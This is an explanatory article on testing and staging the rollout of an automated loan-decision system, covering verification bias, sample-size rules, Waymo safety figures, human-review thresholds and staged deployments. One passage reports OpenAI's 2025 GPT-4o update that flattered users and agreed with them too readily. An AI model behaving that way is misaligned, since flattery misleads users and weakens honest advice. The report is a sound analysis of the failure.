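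The cost to the lender may be modest. If it earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $6,000 on each default, the 50 loans with four defaults bring in 46 × $1,000 − 4 × $6,000 = $22,000. With ten defaults, it would lose $20,000. In return, it gets evidence it can use on every later application.

The experiment also harms the borrowers who default. Sole traders are personally liable for their business debts, so they may lose savings or a home as well as their credit rating. They asked for the loan, but they didn't know that an underwriter had advised against it. The lender could tell them before they sign, and exclude anyone whom a default would ruin. It could also promise to write off part of the debt if the business fails, which seems fair because the lender gains from the experiment whether or not the loan is repaid. But a borrower who knows about the promise may try less hard to repay,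 which would make the result less informative about ordinary loans.

If a court released bail defendants by lottery for research, some might attack people who never agreed to take part. But defendants are presumed innocent, and jailing those who would have behaved well is also a serious harm. A lottery might be defensible for petty offences where judges often disagree, but it would be hard to defend for murder. The random assignment of judges already works somewhat like a lottery, since the same defendant may be released or jailed depending on who hears the case. Researchers who use these differences between judges are learning from an unfairness that already exists.

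Even a limited lottery is hard to imagine after a cardiac arrest, because doctors would have to continue life support for randomly chosen patients against their own judgement and perhaps the family's wishes.

### Checking only what the system flags

Sometimes information is missing because nobody did the check that would have provided it. Suppose a system reads scans from 1,000 patients and flags 100 of them. Doctors give all 100 flagged patients a definitive test and find that 80 are ill. They also test a random 90 of the 900 unflagged patients and find that nine are ill. The system flagged 80 of the 89 tested patients who were ill, an apparent sensitivity of 90%.

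That number is far too high, because the doctors tested every flagged patient but only a tenth of the others. Nine of the 90 unflagged patients they tested were ill, which is 10%, so about 90 of all 900 unflagged patients are ill. The system therefore caught 80 of about 170 ill patients, a true sensitivity of about 47%. This error, called verification bias, usually makes a system seem better at finding illness than it is, because the people it misses are the least likely to get the definitive test.

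Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the correction in 1983. It uses the share of ill patients separately among those with a positive and those with a negative result, which a random check measures correctly, and combines them according to how common each result is:

sensitivity = P(flag) · P(ill | flag) / [P(flag) · P(ill | flag) + P(no flag) · P(ill | no flag)].

With these numbers it gives

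(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.08 / 0.17 = 47%.

The same bias makes the system look worse at clearing healthy people. Of the 101 healthy patients whom the doctors tested, the system had cleared 81, or 80%. Among all 1,000 patients, it had cleared about 810 of 830 healthy people, or 98%.

The correction depends heavily on those nine ill patients. Nine in 90 is consistent with a true illness rate of 5% to 18% among unflagged patients, which puts the sensitivity between roughly 33% and 66%. Testing more unflagged patients would narrow this range, but learning more about the flagged ones would hardly help.

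How the 90 patients were chosen matters as much as how many there were. If doctors test the unflagged patients who have symptoms, the 10% illness rate among those tested will overstate the rate among the rest, and the corrected sensitivity will be too low. Begg and Greenes's method can correct for this if the records show the symptoms, by doing the calculation separately for patients with and without them. It can't correct for choices based on a doctor's unrecorded hunch. Without any assumption about the 810 untested patients, the sensitivity could be anything from 9% to 90%.

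A silent trial keeps the system's flags from influencing who gets the definitive test. But doctors still choose whom to test, and they tend to choose patients with visible signs of illness. If the system relies on the same signs, the sick patients it flags will again be more likely to be tested than those it misses. A hospital can avoid this by testing a random sample of all patients.

The lender could easily create verification bias itself. If the system flags tax returns that may be forged, and staff investigate only those, the lender will learn how many flags were false alarms but not how many forgeries the system missed. Investigating a random 5% of the unflagged returns each month would let the lender estimate that number. This takes staff time and may annoy some honest applicants, but it doesn't require making any risky loans.

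### When treatment makes a correct warning look false

Recorded outcomes can also be misleading when somebody acts before the predicted event can happen. Suppose a model in a silent trial warns that 100 patients will get seriously worse, and 80 of them would do so without treatment. Doctors notice the same signs in 50 of the 80, treat them, and prevent the crisis in 40. The records then show that only 40 patients got worse, so the model's warnings appear to have been right 40% of the time instead of 80%.

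In the notation of the first section, the model predicted Y(no treatment), but the hospital recorded Y(treatment). The model therefore looks worse when the doctors are better. If it performs worse at a second hospital, the reason may simply be that the second hospital provides better care.

Treatment can distort the data used to train a model as well as the data used to test it. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because the hospital had sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger.

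One partial solution is to count a warning as correct if the patient either got worse or received the treatment. Suppose the doctors also treated ten of the 20 patients who would have been fine without it. This measure would then give 90%, which is too high because it counts those ten unnecessary treatments as successes. If the treatment never makes anyone worse, the true figure must lie between 40% and 90%. To narrow the range, the hospital could ask doctors who haven't seen the model's predictions to judge from the records which treatments were necessary.

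Where possible, it is better to predict an outcome that treatment doesn't erase, such as whether a patient had sepsis, which remains true after the patient recovers. The outside evaluation of the Epic Sepsis Model that Liu, Raji and colleagues cite counted patients with sepsis, and found that the model missed 67% of them while raising alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Good care can't explain those misses, as it could if the evaluation had counted only deaths.

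Treatment decisions can also make a wrong prediction look right. If a model predicts that a comatose patient won't recover, and the doctors independently reach the same view and withdraw life support, the patient dies. The prediction is then recorded as correct, whether or not the patient would have woken up. Hiding the prediction from the doctors doesn't prevent this, because they look at many of the same signs as the model.

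A lender faces the same problem when an underwriter changes the terms of a loan. Suppose the system and the underwriters agreed on 450 applicants, but the underwriters asked 90 of them for a guarantor, someone who promises to pay if the borrower can't. The system would have lent to those 90 without one. Their repayments don't show what would have happened on the system's terms, so the number of unknown outcomes rises from 150 to 240. The lender can at least count these cases by recording the terms of every approval and having the system propose terms as well as a decision.

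## How many cases are enough

Even if a lender samples applications fairly and scores every answer correctly, it still needs enough of them to support what it wants to claim about the system. Forty applications may be enough to show that a system is hopeless, but they can't show that it makes a particular mistake less than once in a thousand applications.

The lender can check every application, including those it refused, for tax returns misread so badly that a loss looks like a profit.

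### What a clean run supports

Suppose the system has read n returns without such a mistake. If its true mistake rate is p and the returns are independent, the chance of this clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The lender wants the highest p at which a clean run would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives

p ≈ 3/n.

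By the rule of three, if a system makes no mistakes in n returns, its true error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. The limit is 1% after 300 returns and 0.1% after 3,000. The confidence level means that a system with a true error rate of 1% or more would complete 300 returns without a mistake at most 5% of the time. The rule applies only if the grader would have noticed any mistake and future returns resemble these.

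A good system can easily fail this test. One that misreads 0.5% of returns really is below 1%, but it has only a 22% chance of reading 300 in a row correctly. The lender can allow a few mistakes if it tests more returns:

| Mistakes allowed | Returns needed for "below 1%" | Returns needed for "below 0.1%" | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes the 1% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 22% |
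| 1 | 470 | 4,700 | 32% |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 3 | 770 | 7,800 | 46% |

The lender has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it plans for 300 returns, finds a mistake and then switches to the second row, it gives a bad system an extra chance to pass.

### Returns from the same accountant

The lender receives 3,000 applications in three months, but they may not be independent. Suppose 100 accountants prepared 30 returns each, and each accountant sets out the figures in their own way. If the system misreads one return from an accountant, it is more likely to misread that accountant's other returns.

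Let ρ be the correlation between the results for two returns from the same accountant, and m the number of returns per accountant. Each return is correlated with m − 1 others, which multiplies the variance of the average mistake rate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. The returns are then worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = 3,000 / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With m = 30 and ρ = 0.1, this is 3,000 / 3.9, or about 769. A clean run would then support a limit of about 0.4% instead of 0.1%. The 0.4% is approximate because the formula describes the variance of an average, not the chance of a clean run.

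More returns from the same accountants would help very little, because the effective number of returns can't exceed 100 / 0.1 = 1,000 however many each accountant sends. If the 3,000 returns came from 300 accountants with ten each, the effective number would be about 1,580.

If the run has no mistakes to compare, the lender can't estimate ρ from it. It could instead check whether smaller errors, such as misread dates, cluster by accountant. It should also avoid counting the same return twice. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for use, treats repeated runs on one case as a single case and recommends grouping cases from the same patient or customer when calculating margins of error.

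Cases from the same period can also be linked. If the tax office introduces a new form in April, the system may misread every return that uses it, even if it read 3,000 returns without error from January to March.

### Testing both on the same files

To find out whether the system is more accurate than the underwriters, the lender needs far fewer files if both work on the same ones than if they work on different ones.

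Suppose again that the system is right on 95% of files and the underwriters on 90%. Let b be the share of files where only the system is right, and c the share where only the underwriters are. With n files, the variance of the measured difference is

[b + c − (b − c)²] / n.

If the two fail on the same difficult files more often, b + c is smaller and the comparison is more precise. The table shows roughly how many files the lender needs for an 80% chance of detecting the five-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

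| Design | Files needed |
|---|---|
| Different files for each | 860 |
| Same files, unrelated mistakes | 430 |
| Same files, both wrong on 4% of them | 210 |

In the last row, the lender would expect about 15 disputed files, with the system right on 13 and the underwriters right on two. If the system and the underwriters were equally good, each dispute would be like a coin toss, and a split at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

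A shadow deployment provides this comparison at no extra cost, though only for files on which someone can score both answers.

### Looking at the results every day

The 5% significance level assumes that the lender checks the results once, at a time it chose beforehand. If it checks every working day and stops as soon as the result is good, it is much more likely to be misled. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 that with 20 evenly spaced checks, or about a month of working days, the chance of finding a "significant" difference where none exists rises from 5% to about 25%.

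Waiting for a clean run causes the same problem. A system that misreads 2% of returns has only a 0.2% chance of reading the first 300 correctly after a fixed starting date. But if the lender restarts the count after every mistake, there is about a 40% chance that a clean run of 300 will occur within a year's 12,000 applications. If the system misreads 1%, such a run is almost certain.

Some tests allow repeated looks. One is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose the lender considers a mistake rate of 2% unacceptable and hopes that the true rate is 0.5%. It keeps a score, which starts at 1:

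- after each correct reading, it multiplies the score by 0.995 / 0.98, or about 1.015;
- after each mistake, it multiplies the score by 0.005 / 0.02, or 0.25;
- if the score reaches 20, it concludes that the rate is below 2%.

Each multiplier is the probability of that result at a rate of 0.5%, divided by its probability at 2%. If the true rate is 2%, the average multiplier is

0.98 × (0.995 / 0.98) + 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.995 + 0.005 = 1.

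The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. Someone who starts with $1 and can't borrow has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding $20. If the true rate is above 2%, the game is worse than fair and the chance is even lower. The lender can therefore check the score after every return without exceeding a 5% risk of accepting a bad system.

With no mistakes, the score reaches 20 after 198 returns, and each mistake adds about 92 more. If the lender checked only once, at a time fixed in advance, 149 clean returns would be enough to support "below 2%", so being able to check at any time requires about 50 more returns. The lender can also give up if the score falls to 0.1. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% has at most a 10% chance of ever falling that low.

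The lender must set the multipliers in advance, and the returns still have to be independent. If the developers change the system during the trial, the score should go back to 1. Restarting is only a partial safeguard, because each restart creates another chance for a bad version to pass.

### Failures too rare to wait for

The rule of three becomes impractical when a failure is both severe and rare. Suppose the lender wants to show that the system sends one applicant's tax return to another less than once in 100,000 applications. It would need 300,000 applications without this error, which would take 25 years. It would be quicker to prevent the error by removing the system's ability to send documents.

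Developers of driverless cars can't remove the danger so easily. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far such cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need about 275 million miles without a death:

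n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take far longer. The margin of error on a count of x deaths is about 1.96 · √x, so a relative precision of 20% requires

x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths.

At the human rate, that would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same hundred cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough evidence on injuries.

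Ten years later, the driverless taxi company Waymo has driven almost the distance in the first calculation. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. But the calculation requires 275 million miles without a death, and Waymo doesn't publish a separate count of fatal crashes. The company still considers the distance too short for a statistically significant finding on deaths. Average American drivers would have caused only about three deaths in that distance.

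For crashes that caused serious injury or death, Waymo reports a 95% reduction compared with human drivers on similar streets. The figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, and chance can't plausibly explain a difference that large. The results for individual cities need more care. Waymo gives a reduction of 100% in three of them because it recorded no such crash there, but the rule of three supports very different claims:

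| City | Miles driven (millions) | Crashes expected from human drivers | Human rate per million miles | 95% upper limit for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.22 | 0.35 |

In Los Angeles, the upper limit is less than a third of the human rate. In Atlanta, it is above the human rate, and human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash. Waymo also leaves a crash out of this category while it waits for the police report, so a count of zero may later rise.

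These are the company's own figures, although it publishes the underlying data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers had, but a rate 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The human comparison covered 222 billion miles, but this didn't make the Austin result more precise because, as Waymo explains, almost all the uncertainty comes from the smaller record. Similarly, the lender can't make up for a short trial of the system by adding ten more years of underwriters' decisions.

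With so few events, the definition of a failure matters, because a single extra death raises the upper limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, but only if something touched its own vehicle, because police data on human drivers work the same way. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and he struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. That death would presumably count, though it happened after the published data end. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a Waymo that stopped on a freeway after a routing error. An SUV trying to get round it collided with a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Neither vehicle appears to have touched the Waymo, so the rule would exclude the crash.

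Simulations can help. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and found that its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But reconstructing human crashes can't reveal mistakes that human drivers rarely make, such as stopping on a freeway because of a routing error.

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a car. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) notes that certain safety-critical systems had to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one machine. The original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), argued that such requirements often go beyond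 what anyone can demonstrate, even if the software meets them.

Part of their argument concerns how little a clean run predicts. Suppose that before testing, every failure rate seems equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another s hours is

t / (t + s).

If s equals t, this probability is one half. A machine that has run for a year without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another year, unless there is some other reason to trust it. To be confident about a billion hours after a few thousand hours of testing, an engineer must have been almost as confident before the test began. Littlewood and Strigini considered possible sources of that confidence, including careful development, similar earlier products and several versions of the software checking one another, and concluded that none could justify it at such extreme levels. According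 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Borrowing evidence from a related task

The lender's claims are much less ambitious, so evidence from elsewhere could help considerably. Suppose the system has read 1,000 files on salaried borrowers and made ten serious mistakes. The lender can use Bayesian statistics to combine this record with the results on sole traders.

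The lender starts with a prior, which describes what it believes about the mistake rate before seeing any of the new cases. A convenient form is the Beta distribution. Beta(a, b) works roughly as if the lender had already seen a mistakes and b correct answers. If it then sees x mistakes in n new cases, its belief becomes Beta(a + x, b + n − x), and its estimate of the rate is

(a + x) / (a + b + n).

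Salaried borrowers' files are only partly similar, so the lender might count each as a tenth of a case. That gives Beta(1, 99). If the system then makes three mistakes on 100 sole traders' returns, the estimate is (1 + 3) / (100 + 100) = 2%. The result depends on the weight:

| Weight of each salaried file | Prior | Estimate after 3 mistakes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Beta(10, 990) | 1.2% |
| One tenth | Beta(1, 99) | 2.0% |
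| None | No prior | 3.0% |

The prior can also reduce the number of clean returns needed. With Beta(1, 99), the 95% upper limit after n clean returns is about 3 / (99 + n), so the lender needs about 200 clean returns instead of 300 to support "below 1%".

But the lender chose the weight without knowing how similar the two tasks are. Beta(1, 99) implies that the lender is 99.4% sure the mistake rate on sole traders' returns is below 5%, before the system has read any. Results on payslips don't justify that much confidence about tax returns. Borrowed evidence would save the most work on a new task, but that is also when the lender has the least basis for deciding how much to borrow.

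One safeguard is a mixed prior. The lender gives a 50% chance to Beta(1, 99) and a 50% chance to the old files being irrelevant, in which case every mistake rate is equally likely. If the system makes ten mistakes on 100 returns, the mixed prior gives an estimate of 10.6%, compared with 5.5% from Beta(1, 99) alone, because that many mistakes would be very surprising if the old files were a good guide. But if the first 200 returns are clean, both priors lead to almost the same conclusion, so the mixed prior offers little protection against mistakes too rare to appear in the trial.

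Experience with earlier transfers would be a better basis for the weight. A lender that had already introduced the system for car loans, mortgages and credit cards could see how much the system's mistake rate differed between them. A lender with only one related task can't measure this.

### Evidence from an earlier version

Software changes often, so a lender that restarts its case count after every update might never finish a trial. The lender can still count some of the old version's cases if it checks what changed.

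For a task like reading tax returns, the lender can run the new version on the old returns. Suppose it has 3,000 graded returns and the new version gives a different answer on 30. The other 2,970 grades still apply, so staff have to check only 30 answers. The two versions' mistake rates on these returns can differ by at most 30 / 3,000, or one percentage point. If a version can give different answers to the same return, the lender needs to run each return through it several times.

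The lender has to be careful if the developers used those same returns to improve the system. Suppose the old version made three mistakes on the 3,000, the developers fixed them, and the new version gets every return right. That perfect score doesn't support "below 0.1%", because the developers knew which mistakes to fix. The old version's record supports a limit of about 0.26%. If the fixes changed nothing else, the new version is probably no worse than that, but the lender would need to test it on new returns to support a stronger claim.

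Old records are less useful for an agent, because one changed step can alter everything that follows. If only the reliability target or the cost of human review changes, Chatrath and colleagues recalculate from existing results. If the grading standard changes, they regrade the stored runs, provided the records contain everything the new standard requires. If the agent, its tools or the kind of case changes materially, they run the cases again.

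Waymo combines the miles driven by all its software versions, arguing that researchers commonly do this for safety technology and that dividing the data would make the results less precise. This is a reasonable way to measure the service's overall effect on road safety, but it provides weak evidence about the latest release. A new version as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 12% chance of covering its first ten million miles without a serious crash, and one or two such crashes would barely change the combined record. Waymo uses a separate process to approve each new version before release.

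### Choosing which cases go to a person

Developers can also fit a rule about human review too closely to the cases used to design it. Suppose the loan system gives each answer a confidence score, and the lender accepts answers above a threshold and sends the rest to an underwriter. If the lender tries 50 thresholds on the same files and keeps the one that works best, part of that threshold's success on those files is luck.

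READY, the method Chatrath and colleagues propose, avoids this by choosing the rule on one set of cases and testing it on another. Scale AI, which published the method in September 2026, sells data and evaluation services for AI, so it has a commercial interest in persuading organisations that they need such tests.

The researchers tested 16 AI systems on the same 750 questions about patients' medical records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The answers were known, and each system stated its confidence. The researchers used 375 of the questions to look for the confidence threshold that required the least human review while meeting a target, then tested that threshold, unchanged, on the other 375.

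If the system handles a share c of cases alone and gets a share a of them right, and the reviewer gets a share h of the rest right, the combined reliability is

c · a + (1 − c) · h.

No clinicians reviewed the cases, so the researchers assumed h was 90%. They required the 95% lower limit for combined reliability to be at least 76%.

Without human review, two of the systems had almost the same accuracy on the first set, 72.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 72.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. To qualify at 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. With 1,000 cases a month, GPT-5.4 would need 96 more reviews. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to whether its answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.60 for GPT-5.4. The combined results imply that Sonnet 5 was right on about 84% of the cases it handled without review, and GPT-5.4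 on about 78%.

Some thresholds that barely met the target on the first set of cases failed on the second. GLM-5.2 needed review of 10.9% of cases and reached a combined reliability of 76.2%, but it failed because its lower limit was 72.5%. To allow for such failures, the researchers had required each threshold to beat the target by five points on the first set. Across the range of targets they tried, 95% of the chosen rules qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

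The review percentages are approximate. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 finished well above the target, with combined reliability of 82.8% and 85.6%, so both could have met it with less review. Some systems also use only a few confidence levels, so their thresholds can be set at only a few values. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the same accuracy as MiniMax-M3 on the first set and a better confidence signal, but it needed review of 61.9% of cases, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems across many targets.

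Whether a system qualifies also depends on how accurate its reviewers are assumed to be. They receive the cases on which the system was least confident, which may also be harder for people. GPT-5.4 qualifies only if reviewers get at least 80.5% of these cases right; for Sonnet 5, the minimum is 67.7%.

READY also requires a representative set of cases with known answers, which a new task lacks. The lender could use it only after several hundred applications had gone through a shadow deployment and experts had graded the system's answers. A senior colleague could then check the underwriters' decisions on the files where the system was least confident, which would let the lender measure the reviewers' accuracy instead of assuming it.

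## Handing over real decisions in stages

During shadow testing, none of the system's answers reach applicants. A staged rollout begins sending them to applicants, a few applications at a time.

### What only action can reveal

A loan applicant who gets an answer in two minutes may behave differently from one who waits a week. She may be more likely to accept the loan. If refused, she may apply again the same evening with a higher stated income. None of this can happen while the system only logs its answers.

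Users' first reactions can also be a poor guide to how well a system will work. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily. OpenAI said that the few users who tried the model in a small A/B test before the release had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured flattery. After the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions and began a full rollback the next day. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the test results over the testers' impressions.

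A larger test would probably not have helped. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Most people enjoy compliments, so a test of whether they like the answers will favour a flattering model. This bias would be the same with a few thousand users or with all 500 million weekly users reported in OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

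A system that acts also has to work with the results of its own earlier actions. Suppose the loan system misreads a trader's income as $60,000 instead of $40,000 and saves that figure in her file. When she applies for a second loan, the system relies on the file and makes a second bad decision. In a shadow run, the underwriter's correct figure would have gone into the file, so the system would not have made the second mistake.

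### Choosing the first share

Suppose the system makes a serious error on 1% of applications. If it decides all 1,000 in a month, the lender can expect ten such errors, but if it decides a random 10%, the lender can expect only one. The chance of seeing at least one error in 100 applications is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

So the month has more than a one in three chance of passing without an error. If the true error rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing one is only about 10%.

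| Share decided by the system | Expected errors in a month at a 1% rate | Chance of at least one at a 1% rate | Chance of at least one at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 39% | 5% |
| 10% | 1 | 63% | 10% |
| 25% | 2.5 | 92% | 22% |
| 50% | 5 | 99% | 39% |
| 100% | 10 | almost 100% | 63% |

A small share doesn't reveal a fault at a lower cost in errors, because the lender has to wait for the first error whatever the share. It does reduce the number of further errors before anyone notices the first one and stops the system. If p is the error rate, q the system's share, V the number of applications a month and d the number of months it takes to notice an error, then the expected number of further errors is

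p · q · V · d.

The lender can use this to choose q. Suppose it thinks the error rate could be as high as 5%, takes a month to notice an error, and can tolerate five more errors in that time. The first share should then be at most 5 / (0.05 × 1,000 × 1) = 10%. If an error shows up only as a default a year later, the same calculation gives 0.8%, or about eight applications a month. That is too few to learn much from, so the lender would need an earlier warning sign or smaller loans.

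### Limits and a control group

Before the first stage, the lender writes down what it will measure, which results will stop the rollout, and who can stop it. Otherwise, staff who have worked on the system for a year may find reasons to excuse a bad month.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta releases new versions of thousands of software services in stages. A new version first goes to a few machines or a small region and is checked there. Each check has a measure (such as the share of failed requests), a rule for passing or failing, and a list of the stages at which it applies. If the new version fails a check at this first stage, most of Meta's release systems automatically restore the old version on the affected machines, while others pause and alert an engineer.

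Meta can set a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 1%, or compare the updated machines with similar ones that still run the old version. The comparison is usually more useful because traffic changes with the hour and the day of the week. The lender has the same problem with seasonal changes. If complaints rise from 4% to 6% of applications in the month when the system starts, the cause may be the system or the January tax bills. If complaints also rise to 6% among applicants the underwriters handle that month, the system is probably not to blame. The control group has to run at the same time as the system, and its applicants should be chosen at random.

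The limits are hard to set at a small scale. With a normal complaint rate of 4%, the lender expects four complaints from 100 applicants. If it stops the rollout at six, it will stop a harmless system in 21% of months. If it waits for nine, it will stop a harmless system in only 2% of months but miss a doubling of the complaint rate 59% of the time. Meta lets engineers skip some checks at the smallest stage because there is too little data to draw a conclusion. The lender could likewise skip the complaint check at its smallest stage but still stop for even one serious error.

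Too many false alarms eventually make a check useless, because engineers stop investigating. KL and colleagues report that a year of improvements reduced the share of false alarms at Meta from 12.1% to 2.7%. Two senior engineers classified 500 randomly chosen failures and found only slightly more false alarms than the automatic count had. One improvement lets engineers test a new rule on the past 30 days of data to see which real faults it would have caught and how often it would have raised a false alarm. The lender can test its limits the same way on last year's underwriting records.

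Netflix uses a form of sequential testing to check its canary releases continuously and stop bad ones automatically. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) presents the method, which compares whole distributions as well as averages. If the system answers most applicants faster but makes a few wait for weeks, the average wait may not change, and only the distribution will show the problem.

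Canary releases of AI models have been studied less than those of ordinary software. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers models that developers retrain because the incoming data have changed. The data may still be changing during the canary release, and the new version may have learned from corrupted data. Suppose a fault in the lender's scanner removes minus signs from tax returns, and the developers retrain the system on those returns. While the fault continues, the new version may do better than the old one because it has learned to expect the missing signs, but it will do worse once someone repairs the scanner.

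### Enlarging, holding or withdrawing

The first stage is mainly there to contain damage. To measure whether the system is better than the incumbent, the lender needs a larger share. In a controlled experiment with a fixed number of cases, of which the new version gets a share q, the variance of the measured difference is proportional to

1 / [q(1 − q)].

This is smallest at q = 50%. At 10%, the margin of error is about 1.7 times as wide.

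Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, used this to reform experiments at LinkedIn, which was running more than 5,000 a year. Staff typically enlarged an experiment in four steps and waited about six days at each, whether 5% or 50% of users had the new version. Xu and colleagues point out that such caution can lose more revenue than it saves. If a change reduces revenue by 1%, a test on 10% of users will not detect it even in two weeks, but a test on 50% will detect it in two days. The two-week test loses as much revenue as running the change on the whole site for 14 × 0.10 = 1.4 days, while the two-day test loses as much as running it for 2 × 0.50 = 1 day.

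They recommend up to four phases. The new version starts with a small share of users to limit the risk, and moves on as soon as the risk looks small, without waiting for a statistically significant result. It then stays at 50% for at least a week, so the results include occasional users as well as daily ones. If the engineers worry about server load, they add a short step at perhaps 75%. Finally, they may keep about 5% of users on the old version for a month or more to see whether the effect lasts.

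The lender has to move more slowly because it has far fewer cases. Suppose the underwriters and the system each approve 60% of the applications they receive, and 5% of the underwriters' loans default, compared with 2.5% of the system's. The lender needs about 900 loans from each to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. That takes three months if applications are split evenly. If the system decides only 10% of them, it makes 60 loans a month and would take 15 months to reach 900. Either way, the lender then has to wait for the defaults. A serious lending error also does more harm than an unpopular button on a website, so the lender should require more evidence before leaving the first stage.

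The last of LinkedIn's phases suits the lender well. If the underwriters still decide a random 5% of applications after the system takes over the rest, the lender keeps a small control group and some people who know how to do the work.

If the first stage has passed without problems but has been too short to support the planned claim, the lender keeps the system's share of applications the same. If the system breaks a limit, the lender sends new applications back to the underwriters, but it can't take back loans it has already paid out. The underwriters need enough time for the extra files, so a lender that has dismissed most of them can't withdraw the system quickly.

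### A fault that the small stages missed

Staging can fail even if the engineers follow every step. On 29 May 2025, Google added a feature to the software that checks whether its cloud customers have permission to make a request. According to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025), the new code went out region by region, but the faulty part never ran during the rollout because only a certain kind of policy change would trigger it. Someone made such a change on 12 June. According to a copy of the report from Ventrata, a Google customer, policy data spread worldwide almost instantly. The code crashed, and customers everywhere began to see errors.

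The rollout checked that the new code was present in each region but didn't test the code itself. The engineers had released the program in stages, but not the data that controlled it. According to Google's report, the feature also had no flag, a switch that would have let engineers turn it on one region at a time.

The lender could make the same mistake by introducing the system in spring and treating three quiet months as a pass. If the system has separate instructions for foreign income, they may not have run at all in that time. Before each increase, the lender should check that the stage has included every kind of case it was supposed to test, and submit invented applications for any that are missing. It should also introduce a new lending rule in stages, even if the software that reads the rule hasn't changed.

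Google had at least released the code in stages. KL and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update in July 2024 crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike had not released that kind of update in stages, but began doing so afterwards.

### Other ways to divide the stages

The share of applications is only one of the things that can grow from stage to stage.

| What grows | A possible first stage | What it leaves unknown |
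|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | A random 10% of applications | Rare errors, and how applicants adapt when everyone faces the system |
| Size of loss | Loans up to $5,000 | How the system judges larger businesses |
| Irreversibility | Loans that staff can cancel for a day before paying out | Errors that nobody notices within a day |
| Group of users | Existing customers | How the system handles strangers, including fraudsters |
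| Permission | Suggestions to an underwriter | How the system performs when nobody checks it |

A lender can start by giving the system a random share of all loan decisions or only the decisions on small loans. The random share keeps the mix of cases the same as in full use, whereas good results on small loans don't show that the system is ready for large ones. But limiting loan size provides more evidence for the same risk. Lending $5,000 to 100 borrowers puts as much money at stake as lending $50,000 to ten, and gives ten times as many results. The lender can combine the two methods by giving the system a random share of the small loans.

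Reversibility may be the most useful criterion for deciding what agents can do without approval, because most of what they do is easy to undo. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. Requiring approval only for those would seldom interrupt the work. But Anthropic's own model, Claude, classified each action in isolation. A series of reversible actions can still cause lasting harm, for instance if an agent slowly alters hundreds of records before anyone looks at them.

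### Relaxing approval as a system proves reliable

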